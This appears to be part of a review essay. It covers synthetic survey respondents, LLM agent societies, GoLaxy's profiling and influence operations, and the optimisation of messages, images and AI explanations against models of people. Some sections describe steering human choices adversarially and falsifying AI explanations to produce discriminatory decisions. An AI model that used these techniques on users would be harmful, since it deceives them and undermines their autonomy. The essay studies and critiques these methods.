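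Both distances are 95th percentiles, so the score reflects the people the sample represents worst. A score of 1 means the synthetic sample represents the public about as well as another sample of real people would.

| Source of the respondents | Values survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, after correcting the percentages for each question | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
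| Random answers drawn from the real percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| A statistical model that also copies correlations between questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The language models did worse than drawing each answer at random from the real percentages. The comparison favours the statistical methods because they used the real answers, while the language models had only demographic facts and a few of the synthetic respondent's own earlier answers. Larger models and more reasoning brought some scores close to or below those of the random draws, but no setting beat the model that copied correlations.

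Llama 3.3 70B produced respondents close to typical people and left out unusual ones, the same lack of spread that Peng and colleagues found in their twins. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano instead produced some respondents unlike any real participant. Either fault may be tolerable for a client who wants only a rough national percentage, but not for one looking for a small group with unusual views.

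Accuracy also varies by country and subgroup, and much of the testing uses American surveys. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), which tried the method on a representative survey of Singaporeans, identified only one earlier study of that country. That study got better results for "young, male, Chinese, and Christian" personas than for others. Researchers sometimes use synthetic respondents because a minority is hard to recruit, but the answers may be least reliable for such groups.

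New events are harder still, because a model's training data stops before they happen. Telling the model the news may not be enough, as Zhang and Ma found with twins during the pandemic. Elections are a good test because the result can't have been in the training data. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic data typically missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points across 14 races, compared with 6.4 for averages of ordinary polls on the same day. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, and 14 races is a small sample. The polls weren't very accurate either, but the results don't suggest that synthetic respondents can replace them.

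### Simile and Aaru

Investors are more optimistic. Simile, the company that grew out of the twins of 1,000 Americans, raised another $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion. According to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026), the pharmacy chain CVS used 400,000 of Simile's twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile claims its twins are 85% to 99% accurate. As with other twins, that means little without the score of a simple guess for comparison, and the figure that matters for CVS is how many more patients took their medicine.

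Aaru simulates populations instead of interviewing individuals. It uses census and other demographic data to create thousands of simulated voters, gives them news suited to their demographic, and asks how they will vote (Chua, *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election*, 2024). Semafor's *No people, no problem* (2024) reported an early success, in which Aaru predicted the result of a Democratic primary in New York to within 371 votes.

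In November 2024 the AI polling company Aaru predicted that Harris would narrowly win the Electoral College, and she lost. Its co-founder Cameron Fink told Semafor, in *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024), that "a coin flip is a coin flip". He had a point, because Aaru was about as accurate as some ordinary polls in Arizona and Georgia. American Research Group scored them on a measure where 0 is perfect and negative scores mean too much support for Harris. In Arizona, Aaru scored −0.06 and the Washington Post −0.05. In Georgia, Aaru and CNN both scored −0.02. Aaru had Trump ahead in both states.

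But one accurate primary is too little evidence to establish the method, just as one close election is too little to discredit it. Aaru had also claimed to be better than polling, and polls did well in 2024. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), a review by the American association of opinion researchers, found that the polls had correctly shown a close race. News coverage before an election is full of poll results, so simulated voters who follow the news may owe some of their accuracy to the polls they are supposed to replace.

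Aaru has since moved into corporate research, and Huxiu's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026) puts its value at nearly $1 billion. The article reports that Aaru reproduced a complex survey by the consultancy EY in one day, with closely matching results. It also points out that reproducing past results isn't the same as predicting future ones, and that the industry has no common standard of accuracy. Political campaigns are getting similar offers. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses focus groups made up entirely of simulated voters.

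### A simple model of how opinion moves

A survey, real or synthetic, records opinions but doesn't show how people influence one another. In the simplest model of influence, often called the DeGroot model, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, expressed as a number, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1.

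In an example with three people, A gives a weight of 0.8 to their own opinion and 0.1 each to B's and C's. B and C each give 0.5 to their own opinion and 0.5 to A's. On a scale of support from 0 to 100, A starts at 20 and the other two at 60.

| Round | A | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 28 | 40 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 34 |
| 3 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| Eventually | 31.4 | 31.4 |

The group ends up much closer to A's starting point, even though A was outnumbered. To find each person's influence s on the final consensus, add up everyone's influence multiplied by the weight they give that person. For B this gives

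s_B = 0.1 s_A + 0.5 s_B

so s_B is a fifth of s_A, and the same is true of C. The three shares add up to 1, which makes A's share 5/7, or about 71%, and B's and C's 1/7 each, or about 14%. Raising A's starting opinion by 7 points raises the consensus by 5, while the same nudge to B raises it by 1.

This is the case for targeting opinion leaders, but it assumes that A is as easy to move as B. A gives other people's opinions a total weight of only 0.2, while B gives them 0.5. If A and B respond to an outside message in proportion to these weights, the message moves A only two fifths as far as B, and the advantage of targeting A falls from fivefold to twofold.

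The weights are also hard to observe. If A gave 0.5 to their own opinion and 0.25 to each of the others, A's influence would drop to 50%, but the change wouldn't show up in a follower count. The model's other weakness is that it predicts full agreement whenever everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others, while real publics seldom agree completely.

### Societies of language models

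Some researchers replace the averaging formula with language models that exchange arguments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes AgentSociety, a simulated city with more than 10,000 agents, and OASIS, which simulates X and Reddit with up to a million agents. In OASIS, misinformation spreads, groups polarise and agents copy one another. A simulation can produce these familiar patterns without predicting when they will occur or whom they will affect.

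Light Society is larger still, with a billion agents. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) draws the agents' descriptions from 10,000 profiles based on the World Values Survey, so on average about 100,000 agents share each profile. Running a language model for every conversation would take too much computation, so the researchers recorded how agents run by a language model changed their opinions in sample conversations. They then trained a small network to predict those changes and used it for nearly all of the simulation.

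In the main experiment, agents agreed, disagreed or were neutral about the statement that AI automation will cause mass unemployment. The best-connected 20% acted as influencers. The population moved towards agreement when half the influencers agreed and the rest were neutral, but only to neutral when half disagreed and the rest were neutral. When the statement was that the Earth is flat, the population moved towards disagreement even though half the influencers agreed. In longer runs, opinion settled into a stable mixture instead of the consensus that the averaging model predicts.

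Guan and colleagues validated the small network by comparing it with the full language model in a society of 10,000 agents, and opinion followed a similar course in both. They also ran the billion-agent simulation five times, and the results varied by less than 0.01%. These checks compare the simulation only with a language model or with itself. Changing the language had a much larger effect. In conversations about short videos, agents changed their opinion 30% of the time in Chinese and 25% in French.

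The researchers compared their agents with people in one test, the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The agents' average offer was 41%, within the 40% to 50% that people typically offer. However, the language model's training data probably included those human results, and the game has little to do with how opinions spread. Nobody compared the simulated changes of opinion with what a real public did after a real event. Guan and colleagues say that the outputs are hypotheses to test, not evidence about real societies.

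In *MatrAIx*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) created 8.3 billion descriptions of imaginary people for testing products. Each has up to 1,290 attributes. A program draws most of them one at a time, using statistics on which attributes go together, so that education depends on age, for instance. The personas answer surveys or try out chatbots, websites and apps separately. They don't influence one another, so they aren't a simulated society. A typical test uses about 1,000 of them.

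The public release contains about a million personas. Roughly 600,000 come from sources about real people, and more than half of those come from Wikipedia biographies, whose subjects hardly represent the general public. The team adjusted the release to match world population figures for age, region, gender and urban or rural residence, but that doesn't make the personas' other attributes representative.

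In the main behavioural test, agents acted as their descriptions specified in 366 of 400 trials. An agent described as impatient, for example, should behave impatiently. A useful simulation needs this consistency, but it doesn't show that impatient people behave as the agent does. In a test of a meal-planning chatbot, 66% of personas whose children had left home said they would probably follow the plan, compared with 46% of those changing careers. No such difference was statistically reliable once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. They recommend MatrAIx for screening products before release, but say that studies with people are still needed before applying the conclusions to a real population.

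### When monitoring identifies individuals

A wrong label on one post barely changes a national percentage, but a government may act on that label if it adds it to a file on the post's author. The best-documented examples of such monitoring come from China, where counting posts is already a large industry. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) traces much of the industry's growth to a 2016 directive that required government bodies at every level to respond promptly to surges of public criticism. Courts, hospitals and universities now pay companies to warn them when criticism is spreading.

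One of those companies is GoLaxy, which grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported on its leaked internal documents, which Goldstein and Benson of Vanderbilt University later published as *The GoLaxy Documents*. Most of the dated documents are from 2020 to 2023.

The documents describe a database on Taiwan with files on 170 politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every resident. Taipei Times (2026) reports that it also links 6.2 million articles and posts to about 5,000 social media accounts that GoLaxy had picked as targets. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), summarising an analysis by the Taiwanese group Doublethink Lab, describes a weekly report on 634,448 items of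 online content before Taiwan's 2024 election. Another project would classify people as hardline, friendly, swing or objective.

GoLaxy's main product, GoPro, is meant to use this information to influence people. According to the documents, the company filtered 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users down to about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders, an approach similar to the one implied by the averaging model. GoPro would then write posts for particular audiences and publish them through hundreds of fake accounts. The company also planned to use at least 100 virtual personas to simulate how target audiences think and talk.

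Outsiders have confirmed some of this. Former US officials told The New York Times that American intelligence had information confirming that GoLaxy worked for Chinese security agencies. Doublethink Lab identified four social media accounts that it is confident GoLaxy ran, partly because the company's engineers followed or befriended two of them. GoLaxy denies building a bot network or psychological profiles, and says it mainly uses open-source data.

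There is much less evidence that the system changed anyone's mind. Some of the documents are sales material, so their writers had reason to exaggerate, and the documents don't show whether GoPro ever produced and distributed targeted propaganda automatically. An earlier campaign used fake Facebook accounts to build support for China's Covid policy, apparently with little effect. In Taiwan, the party that China opposed kept the presidency in 2024, though in a weaker position, and experts disagree about whether GoLaxy's work contributed. According to the documents, GoLaxy had profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress, but American officials saw no evidence of an influence operation in the United States.

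The documents describe difficulty in creating convincing fake accounts without the platforms detecting them, and Ohlberg adds that GoLaxy was short of money. She concludes that fully autonomous systems are still largely in testing and that most of the industry relies on human operators with software to help them. Language models have probably made writing the posts easier since then, especially in foreign languages, but operators still need accounts that people trust.

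A separate leak concerns Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of China's internet filtering system. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) found evidence of a system that combines each citizen's internet traffic, location and social connections in a single profile. Geedge's researchers were exploring whether language models could use such data to predict what people the company considered "harmful" would do next, and with whom. In 2024 they reported a shortage of graphics processors and turned to simpler databases of known connections. It is unclear how well the system predicts anything. Since few people organise protests, most of its alarms would probably be false.

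## Choosing inputs by optimising against a model of the person

To choose a message with a model of a person, senders decide which messages they would be willing to send, have the model predict the response to each, and send the one with the highest prediction. In symbols:

x* = argmax f(x), over all x in X

Here X is the set of permitted inputs, x is one of them, f(x) is the response the model predicts, and "argmax" means the input for which f(x) is largest. An input could be a sentence, a picture or a series of rewards. A sender who wants to lower the response picks the input with the smallest f(x). Any limit on X has to come from outside the formula. A charity might allow only true statements about its work, while a fraudster would allow anything that gets a reply.

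A computer can use the model to score each candidate on an existing list. When there are too many possibilities to list, as with images, it can start from one input and repeatedly make small changes that raise the model's prediction. For a series of moves, such as repayments in a game, developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many sequences against the model and learns which ones produce the desired response.

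### Why results fall short of the prediction

A model's prediction is the true response plus an error:

f(x) = g(x) + e(x)

The input with the highest prediction is likely to have both a large true response, g(x), and a large error in its favour, e(x). Suppose that the true effects of a campaign's messages have a standard deviation of one point on a scale of support, and that the model's errors have a standard deviation of two points. If both follow bell curves and are unrelated, the search gives these results on average, compared with a typical message:

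| Messages searched | Predicted effect of the winner | True effect of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 1,000 | 7.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 10.9 points | 2.2 points |

The search is still worthwhile, because the winner is better than a typical message, but it has only a fifth of the effect that the model predicted. More generally:

true gain = r × k × σ

where r is the correlation between predicted and true effects across messages, σ is the standard deviation of the true effects, and k depends on how many messages the search covers (3.24 for 1,000). In the example r is 0.45. This r compares messages, whereas an individual-level correlation compares people. A digital twin could be good at telling which of two voters cares more about taxes and still be poor at telling which of two leaflets would move either of them.

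A search that builds new inputs can move towards ones unlike the model's training data, where its errors are usually largest. The errors can also be systematic. Peng and colleagues' digital twins responded strongly when organ donation was the default, but the real participants didn't. A campaign that used those twins to search for the best tactic might well have chosen to make donation the default.

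A high predicted response to the chosen input is therefore weak evidence that the input works. Researchers have to test it on people, preferably people whose data did not train the model, because the model may have learned quirks of the original group or noise in their data.

### Sentences that raise or lower brain activity

*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024), the sentence study that Schrimpf co-authored, reports such a test. The language network is a set of regions, mainly in the left half of the brain, that respond to speech and text. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. The researchers ran the same sentences through GPT2-XL, an early language model, and fitted an encoding model to predict the language network's average activity from GPT2-XL's internal numbers. On sentences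 left out of the fitting, predicted and measured activity correlated at 0.38. Because of noise, even a perfect model could reach only about 0.56.

The researchers then used the encoding model to score about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts. They picked the 250 with the highest predicted activity and the 250 with the lowest, and scanned new people reading them. They also tried building new sentences by making gradual changes. The table compares activity with the response to the original 1,000 sentences or a sample of them.

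| Experiment | New people | Sentences meant to raise activity | Sentences meant to lower activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing sentences, types mixed together | 3 | +85.7% | −97.5% |
| Existing sentences, grouped by type | 4 | +12.9% | −56.6% |
| Sentences built by gradual changes | 2 | +57% | No reduction |

Existing sentences changed brain activity in the intended direction in both designs, which is impressive for a model fitted to other people. But the size of the change varied too much for 85.7% to be a general measure of how far a sentence can change brain activity. The failure in the last row probably occurred because many of the sentences altered by the search resembled lists of words, and the encoding model had not been trained on such lists.

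For example, the model picked "Turin loves me not, nor will." to raise activity in the brain's language network and "We were sitting on the couch." to lower it. Tuckute and colleagues found that the response depends largely on how surprising and how well formed a sentence is. The network seems to respond more to odd sentences, and neither of these two is likely to persuade anyone.

### Images that target a region

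Other researchers have done the same with pictures. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) combined an image-recognition network with scans of people watching two hours of film clips. Starting from a plain grey image, a program made 2,500 rounds of changes to raise the predicted activity of one of five visual regions. They subtracted the features that the five regions respond to in common, to avoid images that excite the whole visual system. Images made for a region that responds to faces contained parts of faces.

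They then made images from the averaged models of four people and showed them to four others. In three of the five regions, activity was significantly higher for images made for that region than for images made for the other regions. One of the three handles basic visual features, and the other two respond to bodies and faces.

An advertiser would probably start from a real photograph. In *BrainACTIV*, García Cerdas, Sartzetaki and colleagues (2025) describe a method that alters a photograph to raise or lower predicted brain activity while keeping its overall structure. They checked the results with encoding models that had not been used to make the changes. This guards against errors specific to one model, but all the models were trained on the same brain scans, so they may share other errors. The researchers did not show the altered photographs to anyone in a scanner.

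In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) tested images designed to target the amygdala, a deep brain structure involved in emotion, on new people. They averaged encoding models of eight people and chose 65 photographs with a predicted amygdala response near zero. From each photograph they generated one image meant to raise amygdala activity and one meant to lower it. Six new people saw these images, the original photographs, and the photographs with the highest and lowest predicted responses from a collection of 72,000.

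The images meant to raise activity did so, but those meant to lower it produced a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Neither set did measurably better than the best existing photographs, so generating new images had no clear advantage over searching a large library. Chen and colleagues warn that their search may exploit prediction errors on unfamiliar images. Their statistical tests also compared images after averaging the six viewers' responses, so it is somewhat uncertain how well the result would hold in other people.

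The images that raised activity mostly showed faces with strong expressions, including broad smiles. People often associate the amygdala with fear, but a sender who tried to frighten viewers by raising its activity could have shown them smiling faces instead. The effect extended beyond the amygdala. Of the 378 brain regions the researchers examined, 63 responded differently to these images than to the neutral ones, and also responded differently to the highest-ranked photographs than to the neutral ones.

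Personal models may allow finer control. Chen and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which images tailored to one person activated some visual regions more strongly than images made for the average person or for someone else.

### Steering choices in simple games

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict a player's next move in a game from earlier moves and rewards. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer that network towards a chosen goal. Training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too many rounds. The trained adversary then played against new people recruited online.

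In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling or a sad face, earning a cent for each smile. The adversary tried to make them prefer one particular square. Before each choice it set which squares would pay, and it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the whole game. Its main tactic was to place the other square's rewards on rounds when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so the player saw few of them. The model was built from 484 people's choices. When the adversary played 157 new people, they chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

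Another game tested self-control. Players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and had no information about the individual player. The 139 people who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes late in the session, when players were more likely to press by mistake. An influence can therefore exploit a weakness that most people share without being tailored to each person.

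The last game was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, the player received 20 units of money and could give any part of it to the adversary. The experimenter tripled the amount given, and the adversary decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the adversary to earn as much as possible and another to equalise the two sides' earnings.

| Version | Players | How it behaved | Result |
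|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 209 | Repaid generously at first, then cut back, and returned nothing in the last round | Earned more than a partner that repaid at random |
| Fair | 155 | Built trust early, then tied repayments to how much the player handed over | Left a smaller gap in earnings than the selfish or random partner |

The same model of the player therefore served opposite purposes, and only the adversary's goal changed.

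Steering worked less well on people than on the model. In the first game, the adversary got the simulated player to choose the target 76.4% of the time, compared with 70% for real players. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed. They also warn that an adversary can push a model into situations missing from its training data, where its predictions are poor.

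An adversary's success also depends on how well the model it trains against matches people. An adversary trained against a standard learning formula got that formula to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the model of human players to choose it only 58% of the time. Centaur adapts only weakly when rewards change, so it may be a poor substitute for building a new model for each game. An adversary relies on how players react to rewards, and one trained against Centaur could learn tactics that fail on people.

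### Explanations built to change a decision

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied decisions closer to those people make at work. Each participant judged 15 cases with advice from an AI system. Depending on the task, they decided whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. Each recommendation came with an explanation that scored how much each feature of the case had supposedly contributed.

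Li and Yin used data from 272 people to train a model of how users decide. It predicted their decisions with an accuracy of 65% to 79%, depending on the task. A program then searched for the explanation most likely to produce a chosen decision:

e* = argmin L(H(x, m, e), t), subject to sign(e₁ + … + eₙ) = sign(m)

Here x is the case, m is the AI's recommendation, and e is the list of scores that makes up the explanation. H is the model's prediction of the user's decision, t is the decision the designer wants, and L is a penalty that grows as H and t diverge. The constraint requires only that the scores add up to support the AI's actual recommendation. The search started from random numbers and had no access to the AI system, so the final scores need not reflect the AI's real reasons.

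In the harmful version, the designer's goal was discrimination. For example, the explanations were meant to make users judge that men had high incomes and women didn't, or that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants wouldn't. Li and Yin compared 310 people who saw these explanations with 603 who saw explanations from two standard methods. Every group got recommendations from the same AI system.

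A false positive here means that a user wrongly predicted a high income or a new offence. The gaps in false positives between the sexes and between the races were significantly wider with the manipulated explanations. In the bias task, the manipulation widened the gap in false negatives between texts from the political left and right. The evidence for the toxicity task was weaker.

In the helpful version, which 276 people saw, the program steered users towards the answer that a separate model rated most likely to be right. This significantly improved their accuracy in three of the four tasks. The exception was the toxicity task, where people using standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time. The helpful version could still count as process harm without outcome harm under Akbulut and colleagues' distinction, because users reached better answers through explanations designed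 to move them, regardless of whether those explanations reflected the AI's actual reasons.

Users rated the manipulated explanations about as useful, clear and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't notice anything wrong. That is plausible, but each participant saw only one kind of explanation, with nothing to compare it to, so the result doesn't show that a warned user would miss the manipulation.

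It is also unclear how much the model of the user added. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people AI answers with explanations that varied in reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Participants trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as right answers with ordinary ones. The most effective explanations read like an expert's, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Fan and colleagues used no learned model of the user. To measure the value of such a model, Li and Yin would have had to compare their explanations with generic misleading ones. The game with two squares needs a similar comparison, between the adversary and a hand-designed schedule of rewards.

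### Advertising tools built on TRIBE v2

Some developers already offer tools that choose content by its predicted effect on the brain. Yesilyurt (2026), in *How I Turned Meta AI's Brain Scanner Model Into a Free SEO*, describes NeuralSEO, a tool launched in the same month as TRIBE v2. The user enters a search term, a language model writes 10 to 20 titles for a web page, and TRIBE v2 predicts the brain's response to each. The tool then ranks the titles by predicted clicks. Yesilyurt calls it experimental and gives no evidence that the higher-ranked titles get more clicks.

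Similar tools score advertisements and videos. *Ad Brain Scorer* compares advertisements on seven measures, including "emotional engagement". Bhartiya's *TRIBE Virality* scores short videos from 0 to 100. NeuroPeer's *Technical Manifesto* defines a "Hook Score" as activity in the nucleus accumbens, a reward region deep in the brain, during the first three seconds. It describes this link between brain regions and marketing measures as its own interpretation, not one from the TRIBE v2 paper.

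These sites show that people want to use brain models to pick advertisements, but they are not evidence that this works. Yesilyurt mentions that TRIBE v2 has a non-commercial licence, so a company would presumably need Meta's permission to use it to sell products.

Brain scans have helped to predict which songs became popular, which crowdfunding projects succeeded and which news articles people shared, according to studies reviewed by Sahu and Pandey (2026) in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*. But those studies measured brain activity, whereas TRIBE v2 calculates it from a video.

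Sahu and Pandey tested whether the calculated activity predicts behaviour. They used the released model to predict how strongly each second of the first minute of 48 YouTube videos would activate the cortex, then compared the predictions with YouTube's record of the moments that viewers replay most. After adjusting for general trends over each video, the correlation averaged 0.058 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.15), compared with 0.040 for loudness alone. Separate measures for visual, auditory and other parts of the cortex did no better, and videos with stronger predicted activity didn't have more views or likes.

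In one analysis, a formula trained to predict replays from the brain model's output did no better than a prediction that used only the average replay pattern of the other videos. Both reached a correlation of 0.47. The formula had apparently learned that viewers tend to replay certain parts of any video, such as the opening. A company selling engagement scores could report the 0.47 without realising that the brain model had contributed nothing.

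The study is small, all its videos were already popular, and replaying a moment isn't the same as buying a product. Sahu and Pandey also used output that covers only the surface of the brain, which leaves out the nucleus accumbens. A model that includes this region might do better. NeuroPeer would need such a model for its Hook Score to match its description.

Even the predictions of brain activity may be unreliable for advertisements. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 on people watching videos and listening to speech, so a still image or a page title read aloud by a computer is an unusual input. Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026), in *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, compared its predictions with an earlier fMRI study of 20 people looking at two types of chart. The model correctly predicted which type would produce more activity in 11 of 14 regions.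 Random guesses would do at least that well about 3% of the time if the regions were independent, but they aren't. Most of the agreement was in visual areas.

The people in the original study were answering questions about the charts, but Nasirzadeh Orang and While had no straightforward way to give TRIBE v2 those questions. An advertiser would have the same difficulty giving the model information about what a viewer is trying to do.

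### From a narrow response to a belief

Even accurate control of brain activity may give little control over what people think. Suppose that a model's predictions are related to persuasion only through the brain activity they describe. Then, for simple straight-line relationships:

r(prediction, persuasion) = r(prediction, activity) × r(activity, persuasion)

In Tuckute and colleagues' experiment, predicted and measured activity in the language network correlated at 0.30 for ordinary sentences in new people. Nobody knows how strongly this activity is related to persuasion, but if that correlation were also 0.30, the predictions would correlate with persuasion at only 0.09. The message ranked highest out of 1,000 would then be about 0.3 standard deviations more persuasive than a typical one. With a model trained directly on persuasion, and a correlation of 0.30, the difference would be about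 1.0 standard deviations.

Someone who wants to change behaviour will therefore usually do better with records of behaviour than with a brain model. Dezfouli and colleagues, and Li and Yin, trained their models only on choices made at a computer, which are similar to the data many websites already collect.

Steering a choice in a game is still very different from changing a belief. A player has no prior opinion about two squares on a screen, sees the result of each choice immediately and gets all the relevant information from the adversary, while a voter has existing loyalties, hears from the other side and can take weeks to decide. None of these experiments followed people after the session to see whether the influence lasted.

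The findings seem most relevant where decisions are quick, opinions are weak and one party controls the information. An official who reads an AI explanation before each of 40 routine decisions works in conditions close to those of Li and Yin's study. A small bias in each decision could add up to serious discrimination over a year, even if the official's beliefs never changed. Experiments on persuasive conversation are better evidence for strongly held beliefs, because they measure people's attitudes directly.

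## What tailoring adds to persuasion

Suppose a campaign has tested a hundred messages and knows which one works best on the public as a whole. Knowing more about each voter is useful only if it lets the campaign do better than sending that message to everybody. Many studies instead compare a tailored message with one written for a different kind of person, or with a mediocre generic one. A tailored message can beat either of these without being more persuasive than the best single message.

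### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from advertising on Facebook. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues advertised a British beauty retailer to women, reaching 3.1 million users. Facebook didn't let advertisers choose an audience by personality, so the researchers targeted people who liked pages whose fans tend to share a trait, such as "Stargate" for introversion and "Making People Laugh" for extraversion. They wrote some advertisements for introverts and others for extraverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences.

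Women who saw the kind of advertisement written for their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw the other kind. This compares the right kind with the wrong one, but an advertiser who knew nothing about personality would find out which kind sells more and use only that. We can use the published counts to work out how that approach would have done, giving the two audiences equal weight. The table includes a second campaign, for a crossword app, which used openness instead of extraversion.

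| Purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached | Beauty retailer | Crossword app |
|---|---|---|
| Each audience sees the wrong kind | 9.8 | 476 |
| Everyone sees the better kind | 13.6 | 746 |
| Each audience sees its own kind | 15.1 | 717 |

For the retailer, the advantage of matching shrinks from 54% to about 11%. With only 390 purchases in the campaign, the remaining difference could be due to chance. For the app, matching had no advantage, because the advertisement written for people low in openness did at least as well as the other one with both audiences.

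*The A-B Test Deception* explains that an advertising platform's algorithm tries to show each advertisement to the users most likely to respond, so two advertisements in the same experiment can reach different kinds of people. In the crossword campaign, one advertisement reached 18,210 people low in openness and the other only 8,926, which suggests that the platforms distributed the two differently. Some of the apparent benefit of matching may therefore come from differences in who saw each advertisement.

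Matz and colleagues judged each person's personality from a single "like". They argue that a fuller profile would probably have worked better.

### Cambridge Analytica

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica offered this kind of targeting to campaigns. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasted that it could move voters from one candidate to another by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities, according to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024). It inferred personality traits from people's personal data and online behaviour, then wrote messages to suit them. The company worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and closed in 2018, after several countries had opened investigations. A British parliamentary committee concluded that targeting people's fears and prejudices in this way contributed to a "democratic crisis".

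Nix was selling a service, so his account of its success is poor evidence. Measuring the effect would have required withholding the tailored messages from a random group of voters and comparing how the two groups voted. Nobody has published such a comparison. The beauty and crossword campaigns give some reason to doubt that the effect was large. The company's use of personal data could be a scandal even if it changed hardly any votes.

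### How much a prediction is worth

A simple example shows what tailoring can gain. A campaign has two messages that are equally good on average, but some people respond better to the first and others to the second. The difference between the two effects varies across people with a standard deviation σ of 10 percentage points. The campaign predicts this difference for each person and sends whichever message it expects to work better. If the predictions correlate with the true differences at r, and both follow bell curves, then

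average gain ≈ 0.4 × r × σ

The predicted differences have a standard deviation of r × σ, so their average absolute value is about 0.8 × r × σ. Choosing the better message instead of an arbitrary one gains half of that.

| Correlation r | People who get the message that suits them | Gain if the messages are equally good on average | Gain if one is 2 points better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.8 points | 0.2 points |
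| 0.8 | 80% | 3.2 points | 2.3 points |

The last column shows why a strong generic message is hard to beat. With a weak model, a lead of only two points for one message removes most of the benefit of choosing between messages. The gain also depends on σ. If people respond to a message in much the same way, even a perfect model of each person adds little. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers dispute how much people's responses differ.

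A digital twin that predicts people's opinions well may still have a low r here, because it is much harder to learn what changes someone's mind than what they think. A pollster can ask for an opinion, but nobody can observe how both messages would affect the same person, because reading the first changes the response to the second. Developers have to send the messages to large random groups and look for kinds of people who respond differently.

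Simulated people don't seem to be a reliable guide to what tailoring adds to persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes a study in which a simulation of users predicted that personalised chatbots would make people behave in a more environmentally friendly way. Real participants who used a personalised chatbot behaved no differently from those who used an ordinary one.

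### Giving a language model personal facts

An experiment by Salvi and colleagues most clearly suggests that tailoring adds to persuasion. They had 900 Americans hold ten-minute written debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who debated a person without them.

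That figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of the personal facts. GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 22%, which was too little to distinguish from chance. Adding the facts raised the odds by roughly another 49% (1.81 divided by 1.22). This is a large effect, but it comes from comparing two groups of 150 people and only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.04). Human debaters did no better when they had the same facts, perhaps because they had little time to use them.

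Larger experiments found less benefit from tailoring. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue with 1,862 Americans about immigration and 1,819 about teachers expressing political views in class. Every approach moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and a message tailored to the participant was not clearly better than a generic one. The experiments could reliably detect a difference of two points, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.8 points from tailoring. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Hackenburg and Margetts likewise found that messages tailored to as many as nine attributes did no better on average than a good generic message.

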